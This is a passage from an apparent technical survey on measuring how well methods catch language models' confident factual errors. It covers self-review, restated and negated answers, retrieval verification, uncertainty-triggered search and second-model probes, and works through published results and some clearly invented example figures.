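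They compared both with other methods on 4,422 answers from four models. Half the answers were errors and half were right, and all had a sequence probability of at least 0.95. The results imply about 600 pairs each for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, 596 for Llama 3.1 8B and 415 for the preference-tuned version of Tülu 3. This is the most direct test of self-questioning on confident errors because the errors and the right answers are equally confident by the same measure.

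An error counts as removed if the model expresses uncertainty or gives the right answer instead. A right answer counts as spoiled if the new output is no longer right. Each cell shows the share of errors removed, then the share of right answers spoiled:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rerun (control) | 3.7% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 0% | 3.2% / 0.3% | 0.5% / 1.2% |
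| "I do not know" instruction | 7.8% / 2.8% | 74.8% / 34.8% | 5.0% / 1.3% | 18.3% / 8.0% |
| Two-turn review | 6.8% / 0.8% | 6.0% / 0.7% | 13.4% / 6.4% | 99.5% / 98.1% |
| Agreement among five samples | 6.3% / 1.0% | 1.5% / 0% | 5.2% / 0.5% | 4.6% / 1.4% |
| Contrasting layers | 6.2% / 0.5% | 5.7% / 19.5% | 3.4% / 1.0% | 2.2% / 1.7% |

Two-turn review removed almost all of Tülu 3's confident errors, but it kept only 1.9% of the right answers because the model replied "I do not know" to nearly everything. This barely differs from discarding every answer, yet the method would rank first in the table by a wide margin if recall were the only measure.

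Llama 3.1 8B responded very differently to the same review prompt, although both models share a base model. The difference must come from later training, so a team that relies on self-review should retest it whenever they change models, even if the prompt stays the same.

For Mistral-7B, review removed 41 errors and an ordinary rerun removed 22. The difference is 3.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.7. Review probably helps a little, but more than half of its apparent effect would have occurred with an ordinary rerun.

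Llama 3.1 8B gained more. Review removed 13.4% of its confident errors. Expressions of uncertainty account for only 3.4 points of that, so the model corrected about 10% of the errors, compared with 3.2% in the control. But review also spoiled 6.4% of the right answers, and by the paper's lowest count this model gives eight confident right answers for every confident error. In ordinary use, review would therefore spoil about 54 right answers for every 13 errors it removed.

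The "I do not know" instruction produced the only large separation between Qwen3-8B's errors and its right answers. But it seems to add only a little over final-layer entropy, which needs no extra instruction. At the same false-alarm rate, entropy would catch about 69% of the errors if its scores followed bell curves.

About 74% of Qwen3-8B's confident answers are right, so 1,000 of them would include about 262 errors. The instruction would catch 196 of these errors and withhold 257 right answers. Of the remaining 547 answers, 88% would be right.

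An instruction has no threshold to adjust, but an evaluator with access to token probabilities could create one by recording how likely the model was to begin its answer with "I do not know" and flagging the answer when that probability exceeded a cutoff. This would show how many errors the instruction catches at a 3% or 10% false-alarm rate. As tested, neither form of self-questioning removed more than 7.8% of the confident errors when it kept at least 97% of the right answers.

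These numbers measure how many errors the model corrects, which is not quite the same as how many a detector would catch. If the model replaces one wrong answer with another, the error doesn't count as corrected, but a detector could use the change as a warning. To measure recall, an evaluator should therefore flag every answer whose meaning changes, whether the original was right or wrong.

The paper's main text and detailed results name different models for the two most extreme results, so anyone citing them should check the model names. The main text attributes the 65.2% of right answers kept under the "I do not know" instruction to Llama 3 8B, and the 1.9% kept under review to Llama 3.1 8B. The detailed results attribute them to Qwen3-8B and Tülu 3 respectively, and the counts there match the percentages (407 of 415 right answers were spoiled, or 98.1%).

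Self-questioning can catch an error only when the model, on review, disagrees with the answer it gave. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* measured how consistently ten frontier models applied 491 concepts between generating an output and evaluating it later. The more consistent models were also more prone to mistakes in a clinical test. Ten models are too few to establish a general rule, and the study did not measure error detection. But the result is a reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as evidence that it is right.

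### Checking restated and negated answers

Relation tests try to provoke a disagreement by changing what the model has to judge. MetaQA, the method from *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, works in four steps:

1. The model gives a short answer in a full sentence.
2. The same model writes several sentences that mean the same and several that mean the opposite.
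3. In a separate query for each sentence, the model judges whether it is true, with "Yes", "No" or "Not sure".
4. The evaluator scores the contradictions and takes the average.

If the original answer is right, the restatements should get "Yes" and the negations "No". Each verdict that fits this pattern scores 0, each one that contradicts it scores 1, and "Not sure" scores 0.5. With N restatements and M negations,

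S = (sum of all N + M scores) / (N + M)

and the method flags the answer if S is at least 0.5.

The paper works through a familiar myth. Asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, the model answers about 10%, and it repeats this when asked again. SelfCheckGPT, an older detector that compares an answer with fresh samples, gives it an error score of only 0.2. MetaQA then produces these verdicts:

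| Sentences the model judges | Verdicts | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four restatements, such as "humans use approximately 10%" | No, No, No, No | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Five intended negations, such as "humans use more than 10%" | Yes, No, Yes, Yes, Not sure | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.5 |

The nine scores add up to 7.5, an average of 0.83. The paper reports 0.75, which would be correct if the table left out a tenth verdict that scored 0. MetaQA flags the answer either way.

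One of the negations, "90% of the brain typically goes unused," is faulty because it restates the myth instead of denying it. The model correctly rejected this sentence, but the scoring rule counted the rejection as support for the original answer. Scoring the sentence as a restatement would have raised the total to 8.5 out of 9. When the original answer is right, a faulty negation raises the score instead, which makes a false alarm more likely.

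MetaQA catches this error because the model repeats the myth when asked an open question but rejects it when shown it as a statement. P(True) might have caught it too, with a single query, because judging a restated answer is close to judging the answer itself. The paper compares MetaQA only with SelfCheckGPT, so it doesn't show that the restatements and negations add anything to plain self-questioning.

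The scoring rule also has a weakness when there are equal numbers of restatements and negations. A model that answers "Yes" to every sentence gets 0 for each restatement and 1 for each negation, so S is exactly 0.5 and MetaQA flags the original answer whether or not it is correct. The same happens if the model always answers "No" or "Not sure". An evaluator should check the verdicts for restatements and negations separately before relying on their average.

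The paper gives precision and recall over all errors. Combined with GPT-4o's error rates, 18% on a corrected version of TruthfulQA and 28% on HotpotQA, they imply these false-alarm rates:

| GPT-4o | Recall, MetaQA | False alarms, MetaQA | Recall, SelfCheckGPT | False alarms, SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, corrected | 46% | 3.6% | 22% | 3.0% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 7.2% | 47% | 8.1% |

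On TruthfulQA, MetaQA caught twice as many errors at almost the same false-alarm rate. TruthfulQA consists largely of popular misconceptions, so the gain may well include errors that the model repeats. But the paper doesn't separate repeated errors from other errors, so the 46% figure can't be used as recall on confident errors.

The SelfCheckGPT baseline may also have been weak. In one place the paper reports a sampling temperature of 0.1 for all experiments, but elsewhere it reports that SelfCheckGPT did best at 0.5. A model's answers hardly vary at 0.1, which puts any method that relies on variation at a disadvantage. MetaQA also needs a lot of computation. It used about 1,600 tokens per question with GPT-4o, compared with about 100 for the answer alone and about 1,900 for SelfCheckGPT.

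### Asking the question another way

An evaluator can change the question instead of the answer. SAC3 (2023), short for semantic-aware cross-check consistency, was an early method of this kind. It rephrases the question several times without changing its meaning, collects new answers, and checks whether they agree with the original answer. It can also ask a second model these questions.

A model may always name Sydney as the capital of Australia but answer "Canberra" when asked which city is the seat of the country's federal government. These answers conflict, so the evaluator can flag the first without knowing which is right.

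Some confident errors depend on how the question is worded, like those that Simhi and colleagues collected, and rephrasing the question can expose them. Rephrasing can also expose an error when the model is wrong under every wording, as long as its wrong answer changes.

Rephrasing may become less effective as models improve. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models and found that the stronger ones handled rewording well when the meaning stayed the same. That should reduce false alarms, since right answers will change less often. But a model that is less sensitive to wording may also repeat its wrong answers more consistently. The study did not track whether individual wrong answers stayed the same after rewording, so the effect on recall is unknown.

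### Removing the keyword behind an answer

A more targeted change removes the part of the question that misled the model. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied questions that give a few clues and ask the model to choose between two people. One example asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton, possibly because it associates him more strongly with the record label.

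Their detector starts from how strongly the model prefers its chosen answer y_c to the alternative y_a, given the question x:

m(x) = ℓ(y_c | x) − ℓ(y_a | x)

Here ℓ is the log-probability of an answer divided by its length. The detector first blanks out each keyword in turn, by replacing the keyword's internal representation with an average one, and records how much m changes. It then removes an influential keyword from the question and repeats the measurements on the remaining keywords.

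A single stage would not be enough, because right answers also depend on individual keywords. Blanking out a keyword shifted the model's preference by an average of 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. Wrong and right answers should differ in what the model prefers afterward. If the record label led the model to Clapton, removing it leaves the clue that rules Clapton out, so the preference should swing to Stewart. If the model correctly chose Stewart because of the All-Stars clue, removing that clue leaves only the record label, which fits both men, so the model should have no clear preference. A classifier trained on labeled answers learns to distinguish these patterns.

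For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.910 on questions where the model demonstrably knew the relevant facts, and 0.794 on the full question set. If the scores followed bell curves, these AUROCs would correspond to recalls of about 73% and 45% at a 10% false-alarm rate. On the known-fact questions, the best detector based on the model's internal states had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.52 for semantic entropy.

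The 0.910 comes from a subset chosen because the model knew the relevant facts. Semantic entropy performed close to chance on this subset, so the wrong answers apparently varied no more than the right ones, and many may have been confident. But Tong and colleagues did not use a confidence rule to select or report these errors. Requiring the model to know the facts also excludes misconceptions, as it does for the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied.

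The result is hard to carry over to ordinary questions because the detector always compares two candidate answers, and in this question set one of them is right. In open-ended use, something has to supply the alternative, and a poor one may make a wrong answer look well supported. For two of the other datasets, Tong and colleagues had a language model generate the alternative, and the AUROCs were 0.92 on a reading-comprehension set and 0.75 on math problems.

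The explanation for the method's success also needs more testing. The method's highest AUROC, 0.949, came on TriviaQA, where by the paper's labels only 11% of the errors involve a misleading association that overrides accessible knowledge. If the detector worked only by exposing such associations, it should have done worse there. The classifier may be using other information in the scores, such as how strongly the model originally preferred its answer. Running the classifier with only that original preference as input would test this.

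The detector did transfer well. It was trained on questions about scientists and had an AUROC of 0.931 when applied without changes to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, so it has not simply memorized facts about particular people. However, the new questions had the same two-candidate form as the training questions.

### When the false answer carries over

All of these methods catch an error only when the model's answer to the changed question is inconsistent with it. If a model consistently treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will accept every restatement, reject every negation and name Sydney under every rewording. Its MetaQA score will then be 0, the same as for a model that correctly answers Canberra.

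Let c be the chance that a confident wrong answer carries over to one changed version, and r the same chance for a confident right answer. If the evaluator flags every answer that fails to carry over, then

recall = 1 − c

false-alarm rate = 1 − r

For example, if 80% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones carry over, the test catches 20% of the errors and flags 3% of the right answers.

More versions help only if they fail on different errors. With five versions and independent failures, flagging an answer when any version fails gives a recall of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. But suppose 80% of the errors are stable misconceptions that carry over to every version, and the other 20% never carry over. Five versions then catch the same 20% of errors as one, while the false-alarm rate still rises to 14% if false alarms remain independent.

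Rewording a question is the mildest way to test a model's belief, and asking about the belief's consequences is stricter. LLaDA, for instance, repeatedly named *Bleak House* as Dickens's last, unfinished novel. An evaluator could ask which novel Dickens published after *Bleak House*. If the model answers *Hard Times*, it has contradicted itself, even if it would have named *Bleak House* under any rewording of the first question. Such follow-up questions take more work to write, and a wrong answer to one can make a correct original answer look suspect.

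### Measuring relation tests on confident errors

The published results for MetaQA and keyword removal do not include recall on errors selected by a confidence rule. An experiment to measure this could start with about 400 hand-checked confident errors and at least as many confident right answers from one model, plus a separate set of right answers for setting thresholds. It should run once on errors where all samples agree and once on errors with high token probability.

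The main difficulty is to separate the effect of changing the question from the effect of asking more questions. Each method should therefore use the same number of queries, say ten:

| Condition | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Ask the original question ten times | The gain from more samples alone |
| Ask ten times whether the original answer is true | The gain from self-questioning |
| Judge ten restatements | The effect of changing the answer's wording |
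| Judge five restatements and five negations | The effect of negation |
| Ask ten rephrased questions | The effect of changing the question's wording |
| Ask ten questions about consequences | Whether the error conflicts with other things the model gets right |

P(True) on a single query belongs in the comparison as well. If it does as well as ten restatements, the extra queries are wasted.

A person should check a random sample of the changed versions, covering both right and wrong answers, before looking at any detector's scores. A double negative or a rephrased question with a different answer breaks the relation, and the test then measures the quality of the rewriting. The checker should record how often the relation breaks, because this limits how low the false-alarm rate can go.

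The evaluator should then set each threshold to flag 3% and then 10% of the confident right answers, and compare recall on the same errors. The evaluator should also record how many of the ten versions each error survived. If most errors survive either all ten or almost none, more rewording will not raise recall much, and detecting the remaining errors will require evidence from outside the model.

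## Testing retrieval verification

In retrieval verification, a search system looks for passages about the answer, and a judge, usually another model, decides whether they support or contradict it. The search doesn't depend on how confident the answering model was, so repeating a wrong answer fifteen times doesn't make it more likely to pass. But the method can miss an error at several points, and an evaluator should count each kind of miss separately because each has a different remedy.

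### Where errors get lost

A typical system works in five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own. "Sydney" is not checkable until the system combines it with the question to give "Sydney is the capital of Australia". In a long answer, "She won it twice" is useless if the split drops the name.
2. Write a search query, from the question alone or from the question and the answer. Including a wrong answer may turn up a passage that corrects it, or it may fill the results with pages about the wrong city.
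3. Retrieve passages. The collection may lack the fact, or the search may rank the right passage too low.
4. Judge whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
5. Decide what to do if nothing relevant turns up: flag the answer, pass it or report it as unverified.

The first three steps determine whether the judge receives usable evidence, meaning a passage from which a careful reader could tell that the answer is wrong. Let e be the share of confident errors with usable evidence, r the share of those that the judge refutes, and f the share of the remaining errors that the system flags anyway. Then

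recall = e · r + (1 − e) · f

In the invented test set with 90 confident errors, suppose the search finds usable evidence for 63, and the judge refutes 48 of them. The system also flags 2 of the 27 errors without evidence:

recall = (63/90) · (48/63) + (27/90) · (2/27) = 50/90 ≈ 56%

The 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65%. A perfect judge would raise recall to 72%, and a search that always found evidence would raise it to 76% with the current judge, so it isn't clear here whether improving the judge or the search would help more.

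To find out why 27 errors had no usable evidence, a person can redo the steps by hand, first correcting the claim, then writing a better query, then searching a larger collection. The first change that brings up usable evidence shows which step failed.

### When the search finds nothing

The same sum gives the false-alarm rate when the evaluator applies it to right answers. Suppose the search finds evidence that settles the matter for 460 of the 560 confident right answers, and the judge wrongly refutes 14 of them. The system also flags 7 of the 100 without evidence. It has then flagged 7% of the answers without evidence whether they were right or wrong, so those flags carry no information. The rule for such answers still has a large effect on the results:

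| Rule for answers without evidence | Confident errors flagged | Confident right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pass them all | 48 of 90 (53%) | 14 of 560 (2.5%) |
| Leave it to the judge, as above | 50 of 90 (56%) | 21 of 560 (3.8%) |
| Flag them all | 75 of 90 (83%) | 114 of 560 (20%) |

Reporting only the last row's recall would make a mediocre search look like an excellent detector. To compare the system with others at a 10% false-alarm rate, an evaluator can flag every refuted answer and a random 42% of the answers without evidence, which catches about 66% of the errors.

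Readers can't see this choice in accuracy figures that leave out unresolved claims. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check individual facts and found the model's verdicts about 100% accurate on a small set checked by people. That figure excludes facts on which the model abstained, so it measures the accuracy of the verdicts but not the share of errors caught.

An evaluator can also test the judge alone by giving it passages that are known to settle the question. Tong and colleagues came close to this when they gave MiniCheck, a model that checks claims against a text, the full profiles of the scientists in their two-candidate questions. Its AUROC was 0.81 in one version and 0.99 in a contrastive version, so the way the judge used the profiles made a large difference. On TriviaQA, where it had no such profiles, the two versions scored 0.66 and 0.82. Missing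 evidence may not explain the whole drop, because the datasets also differ.

### Fact verification against hallucination detection

Fact verification, which checks claims against retrieved text, and hallucination detection, which mostly uses signals from the model, developed as separate fields with separate benchmarks. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested both on the same answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B answered 500 questions from each of six question sets. A larger Qwen model labeled the answers using the reference answers and passages, and human annotators agreed with at least 97% of its labels.

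Su and colleagues compared four verification methods with thirteen hallucination detectors. The verification methods had no access to the reference material. They searched 21 million Wikipedia passages of about 100 words each by keyword and kept the top three. Either a language model or a small trained classifier (BERT) then rated the answer against these passages. Each was tested with two kinds of search query, the question alone and the question together with the answer.

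The AUROCs below are for the two verifiers that searched with question and answer, and for length-normalized entropy, a token-probability score that had the highest average of the thirteen detectors:

| Questions | Llama: entropy | Llama: BERT | Llama: LLM judge | Qwen: entropy | Qwen: BERT | Qwen: LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| NQ-Open | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
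| PopQA | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 2Wiki, comparison | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 2Wiki, bridge | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

(Bridge questions require linking two facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director.)

Averaged over the twelve tests, entropy and BERT both score 0.69 and the language-model judge scores 0.65. Su and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better overall. They compare the best method of each kind in every test, and hallucination detection wins seven of the twelve. But the best of thirteen methods is more likely to win by luck than the best of four.

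Some of BERT's score may not come from the evidence. On Llama's answers to PopQA, BERT scored 0.81, while the language-model judge scored 0.49 with the same passages. BERT had trained on labeled answers, so, like a probe, it may have learned which of PopQA's template questions and answers tend to involve errors. Rerunning BERT with the passages removed or shuffled would show how much of the 0.81 depends on retrieval.

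Adding the answer to the query helped less than the paper suggests. It improved the language-model judge in nine of twelve tests and BERT in six, but the average gain for each was less than 0.01.

Two of the paper's examples show how the judge can fail when the search finds no relevant passage. Llama or Qwen correctly answered that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 *Grinch* film, and the judge called the answer a hallucination. In the other example, the model credited the theme from *S.W.A.T.* to Michel Legrand and Al Burton instead of Barry De Vorzon, and the judge accepted the answer. With a relevant passage, the judge got both right. The prompt told it to treat information missing from the passages as hallucinated, but only the first verdict followed that instruction. An evaluator therefore has to measure f from the verdicts rather than assume it from the prompt. Su and colleagues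 do not report how often either failure occurred.

They also do not separate confident errors from the rest. Their AUROCs can help someone choose a verifier for a similar mix of answers, but they don't give its recall on confident errors, which could be higher or lower. Popular subjects are well documented, which makes their errors easier to refute, but popular misconceptions are well documented too. The missing analysis should take little extra work, because Su and colleagues already drew five extra samples per question for the detectors that need them. They could sort the errors by agreement among those samples and compute recall for each group. (They should first settle how the model produced its main answers, since the paper mentions greedy decoding in one place and a temperature of 0.8 in another.)

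### Results split by confidence

No published evaluation seems to give both a retrieval verifier's recall on confident errors and its false-alarm rate on equally confident right answers. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) comes closest. In that study, GPT-4o-mini answered questions from six question sets using retrieved passages and a knowledge graph, a network of entities and relations extracted from the text. Julka sampled five answers per question at temperature 1.0. For 141 of 339 wrong answers, the samples all agreed.

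The retrieved passages contradicted 67 of these 141 errors, or 48%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 56%. Another check, which looks for a path in the graph from the question to the answer, found weak or no support for 127. At least one of the two checks flagged 134, or 95%.

The 95% makes the checks look much better than they are, because they also flag most right answers. Julka also tested a rule that passes an answer only if its samples vary less than usual for that question set and neither check flags it. About 560 of the 1,117 answers should meet the condition on variation. At least 141 of those are wrong, so at most about 420 are right, and only 79 right answers pass the whole rule. The two checks therefore flag roughly 80% of the right answers whose samples varied little.

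The contradiction check alone may have a much lower false-alarm rate, but Julka does not report one for answers with full agreement. The 48% also comes from checking answers against the passages the model had used to write them. A new search might find better evidence, especially if those passages caused the mistake.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, split errors by token probability. They counted an error as high-belief if the model gave it a higher probability than it gave the average right answer. Three models then answered the TriviaQA questions again with 20 retrieved passages each:

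| Model | High-belief errors, share of questions | Other errors, share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% → 2.6% | 21.5% → 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% → 2.7% | 31.6% → 9.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.6% → 4.1% | 31.5% → 14.2% |

High-belief errors fell by 65% to 72%. For Llama and Qwen, this was about as large as the drop in other errors, and for Mistral it was larger. This is encouraging because a detector could flag every answer that changes once the model is given the passages. If the totals fell because the model corrected these errors, the detector would catch at least 64% of them on TriviaQA. But the table gives only net totals, which would also fall if the model gave the same wrong answers with lower probability.

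The false-alarm rate of such a detector depends on how often retrieval turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) defines the harm rate as the share of questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. Dividing this by the model's accuracy without retrieval gives the share of right answers that the detector would wrongly flag. If accuracy is 70% and the harm rate is 3.5%, the detector flags 5% of right answers. This share may be different for confident answers, so evaluators should compute it on that subset.

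### Evidence that repeats the error

A model's confident errors can come from the same web pages that a search for evidence returns. According to *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), most errors on TruthfulQA persist when the prompt changes, probably because the benchmark collects misconceptions that are common on the web.

One of Julka's examples asks which pharaoh is honored by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian structure. The search led the model to Ramesses II, whose temple stands nearby, and all five samples named him instead of the correct answer, Seti I. But the retrieved passages contradicted this answer, so the evidence check flagged it. In another example, about the Baltic Cup, the passages and the graph both supported the wrong answer and the samples barely varied, so no check flagged it.

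Even a single passage that repeats the error can be enough to hide it. Julka scores K passages, of which n_E support the answer and n_C contradict it, as

score = ½ · [1 − (n_E − n_C) / K]

and counts a score above 0.5 as a contradiction. If one passage refutes the answer, another repeats it and the rest are neutral, the score is exactly 0.5 and the answer passes.

The evidence check also assigns a score of 0.5 when it finds no evidence, which can distort the AUROC. When Julka disabled the fallback searches in a stress test on clinical questions, the check had an AUROC of 0.72. Many wrong answers in this test had no retrieved passages, so they received the default score of 0.5 and ranked as more suspect than right answers with support. Among answers with passages, the AUROC was only 0.56.

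Evaluators can measure how much repeated errors matter by having a person read the passages behind every miss. The 40 misses in the invented example might break down like this:

| Cause | Missed errors |
|---|---|
| No relevant passage | 16 |
| Only passages that repeat the error | 9 |
| Passages disagree, and the judge accepts the answer | 5 |
| A passage refutes the answer, but the judge misreads it | 10 |

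Repeated errors contribute to 14 of the 40 misses. Better sources might prevent those, while a better judge would help mainly with the last 10. Running the same analysis on non-confident errors would show whether this problem is specific to confident ones.

The labels must not come from the same kind of search as the method being tested. Chakrabarti used web checks to decide which claims were unsupported, which is reasonable for studying how errors follow one another. But if web pages repeat an error, such a check may label it as supported, and the error is left out of the count instead of being recorded as a miss.

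### Retrieval triggered by uncertainty

Searching takes time and money, so many systems search only when the model seems unsure. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) measures uncertainty by the normalized negative log-likelihood of the answer. Normalized by length, this is

u = −ln p̄

where p̄ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, the same quantity that the 0.95 rule for confident errors uses. Answers with u at or below a threshold skip retrieval. When p̄ is 0.95, u is just over 0.051, so with any threshold of 0.052 or more, the system never checks an error that is confident by the 0.95 rule. However good the search and the judge are, recall on those errors is zero.

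A trigger based on disagreement among samples also skips verification for errors that every sample repeats. With ordinary passage retrieval, 59% of the wrong answers in Julka's tests showed no disagreement across five samples, so a system that verified only when samples disagreed could catch at most 41% of all errors. More samples help only a little. On one question set, drawing 20 samples instead of 5 lowered the share of errors without disagreement from 79% to 68%.

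*OSCAR* (Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) ran eight parallel generations of a diffusion language model and rewrote the parts where they disagreed, using retrieved evidence where available. This improved answers to TriviaQA. On the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, the generations agreed almost everywhere, so the rewriting was never triggered and the score did not change.

Triggered retrieval nevertheless beats constant retrieval in some published comparisons. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) found that uncertainty triggers gave better answers than retrieving every time, with less than one search per question on average. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar advantage for two trained triggers on five question sets. In these systems the model writes a new answer after the search, so skipping a search can keep misleading passages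 from changing a right answer. A verifier leaves the original answer in place, so these results don't justify skipping the check on confident answers.

Moving the trigger from the answering model to the judge may not solve the problem. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that uses its own uncertainty to decide when retrieved evidence is good enough and when to abstain. In one test, Qwen3-8B both wrote the answers and judged them. Retrieval lowered the judge's uncertainty on 68% to 85% of items and raised it on 14% to 29%, but lower uncertainty doesn't mean the verdict is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that standard uncertainty scores may not rise even when the evidence conflicts with the answer.

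To measure how many catches are lost by using a trigger, the evaluator should run the search and the judge on every answer and record separately whether the trigger would have fired. In the invented example, full verification catches 50 of the 90 confident errors. If the trigger would have fired on only 4 of the 90, and verification catches 2 of those, recall falls from 56% to 2%. The trigger causes the other 48 to be missed, and improving the search or the judge cannot recover them.

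Verifying all 650 confident answers catches 50 errors, or one per 13 verifications. If that is too many verifications, the operator can choose which answers to verify by something other than the model's confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* mentions the popularity of the subject, since models do worse on obscure subjects. Verifying only answers about obscure subjects could catch confident errors about little-known people, but it would miss misconceptions about famous people. The operator could estimate how many errors this method misses by also verifying a random sample of the skipped answers.

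## Testing a second model as checker

Like retrieval, a second language model may supply knowledge that the answering model lacks. Confident errors often depend on the model as much as on the question. When one model gives the same wrong answer every time, another may answer correctly or give a different answer on each draw. A second model can therefore catch errors that the answering model's own signals miss, unless both models make the same mistake.

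### How many confident errors two models share

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, so flagging every Qwen answer that Llama did not consistently repeat would catch about 90% of those errors. This would also flag some of Qwen's right answers, and the false-alarm rate is unknown. Llama is five times as large as Qwen, so some of the low overlap probably reflects its greater knowledge.

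LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B are closer in size. The 347 questions that both got wrong in the tests by Darshan and colleagues divide as follows:

| | Dream repeats a wrong answer | Dream's answers vary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA repeats a wrong answer | 67 | 181 | 248 |
| LLaDA's answers vary | 17 | 82 | 99 |
| Total | 84 | 263 | 347 |

LLaDA and Dream both repeated a wrong answer on 67 questions. That is 27% of the 248 questions where LLaDA did so and 80% of the 84 where Dream did, so the overlap rate depends on which model is the checker. If the models repeated wrong answers independently, both would do so on about 60 questions (248 × 84 / 347), so 67 is only slightly more than chance.

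That is encouraging, but the count doesn't show whether the two models repeated the same wrong answer. It also leaves out every question Dream got right, so it can't show what share of LLaDA's confident errors Dream would expose.

### The cross-model probe

Tan and colleagues used the low overlap to build a cross-model probe, which scores an answer in three steps:

1. The checker V reads the question and the answer that model M gave, in a single pass and without writing anything.
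2. A probe trained on V's hidden states gives the answer an error score s_V, and a separate probe on M's own hidden states gives it a score s_M.
3. The final score is a weighted average of the two:

score = (1 − λ) · s_M + λ · s_V

Tan and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that did best on validation data. Qwen2.5-14B was the checker for the other three models, and Llama 3.1 70B checked Qwen2.5-14B. Each cell shows the range of AUROCs over eight tests, with the mean in brackets:

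| Errors and training data | Own probe | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent, same dataset | 0.75–0.86 (0.81) | 0.81–0.93 (0.86) |
| Self-consistent, other dataset | 0.69–0.79 (0.75) | 0.79–0.88 (0.83) |
| Inconsistent, same dataset | 0.86–0.96 (0.91) | 0.89–0.98 (0.94) |
| Inconsistent, other dataset | 0.86–0.92 (0.89) | 0.89–0.95 (0.92) |

The checker raised the AUROC in all sixteen tests on self-consistent errors, by about twice as much as on inconsistent ones. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, recall on self-consistent errors at a 10% false-alarm rate would rise from about 48% to 61% on the same dataset and from 37% to 52% across datasets. The right answers in these tests did not have to be self-consistent, so recall could differ on a subset limited to confident answers.

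Tan and colleagues also compared four checkers on the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on science questions. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Checker | Best λ | Checker's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

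With a weight of 1.00, the score is s_V, so the 72B Qwen checker worked best when the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer were ignored, and the gain can't come from combining information from the two models. It probably comes from the larger model having learned more and having hidden states that better separate right answers from wrong ones. The same explanation covers most of the gain from the 70B Llama checker, whose probe alone supplies 0.049 of the 0.054 improvement.

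Greater knowledge doesn't explain why the small checkers help. Each small checker's probe is slightly worse than the original probe, yet the average of the two is better than either. The models may hold different information, but averaging two imperfect probes on the same model might also help. Repeating the test with probes from two layers of Qwen2.5-7B would distinguish these explanations.

The evidence for choosing a checker from another family is also thin. At each size, Llama beat Qwen by only 0.01, which could easily be chance in a test set of a few hundred errors. (Llama 3.1 70B also graded the answers, so its probe could benefit from predicting its own grading mistakes, but those were rare.)

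In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found further support for the idea that a checker helps mainly by being more accurate. They used probes on 15 open models to judge true and false claims, then looked for the false claims that two models' probes both accepted. A classifier trained on both models' hidden states had a mean AUROC of 0.82, and one trained on only the better model's hidden states did at least as well. Ranking the claims with stronger probes, trained to predict truth, reached 0.90.

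If the checker's probe is enough on its own, the evaluator doesn't need access to the answering model's hidden states. An open model could then check answers from a model available only through an API, although training the probe would still require labeled errors from the API model.

### Checkers that need no labeled errors

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising the checker finds an answer. For an answer with T tokens, their score is

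CMP = exp[ −(1/T) · Σ ln p_V(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

where p_V is the checker's probability. This is 1 divided by the sequence probability that the checker gives to the answer. If the checker gives it 0.05, the score is 20, however certain the answering model was.

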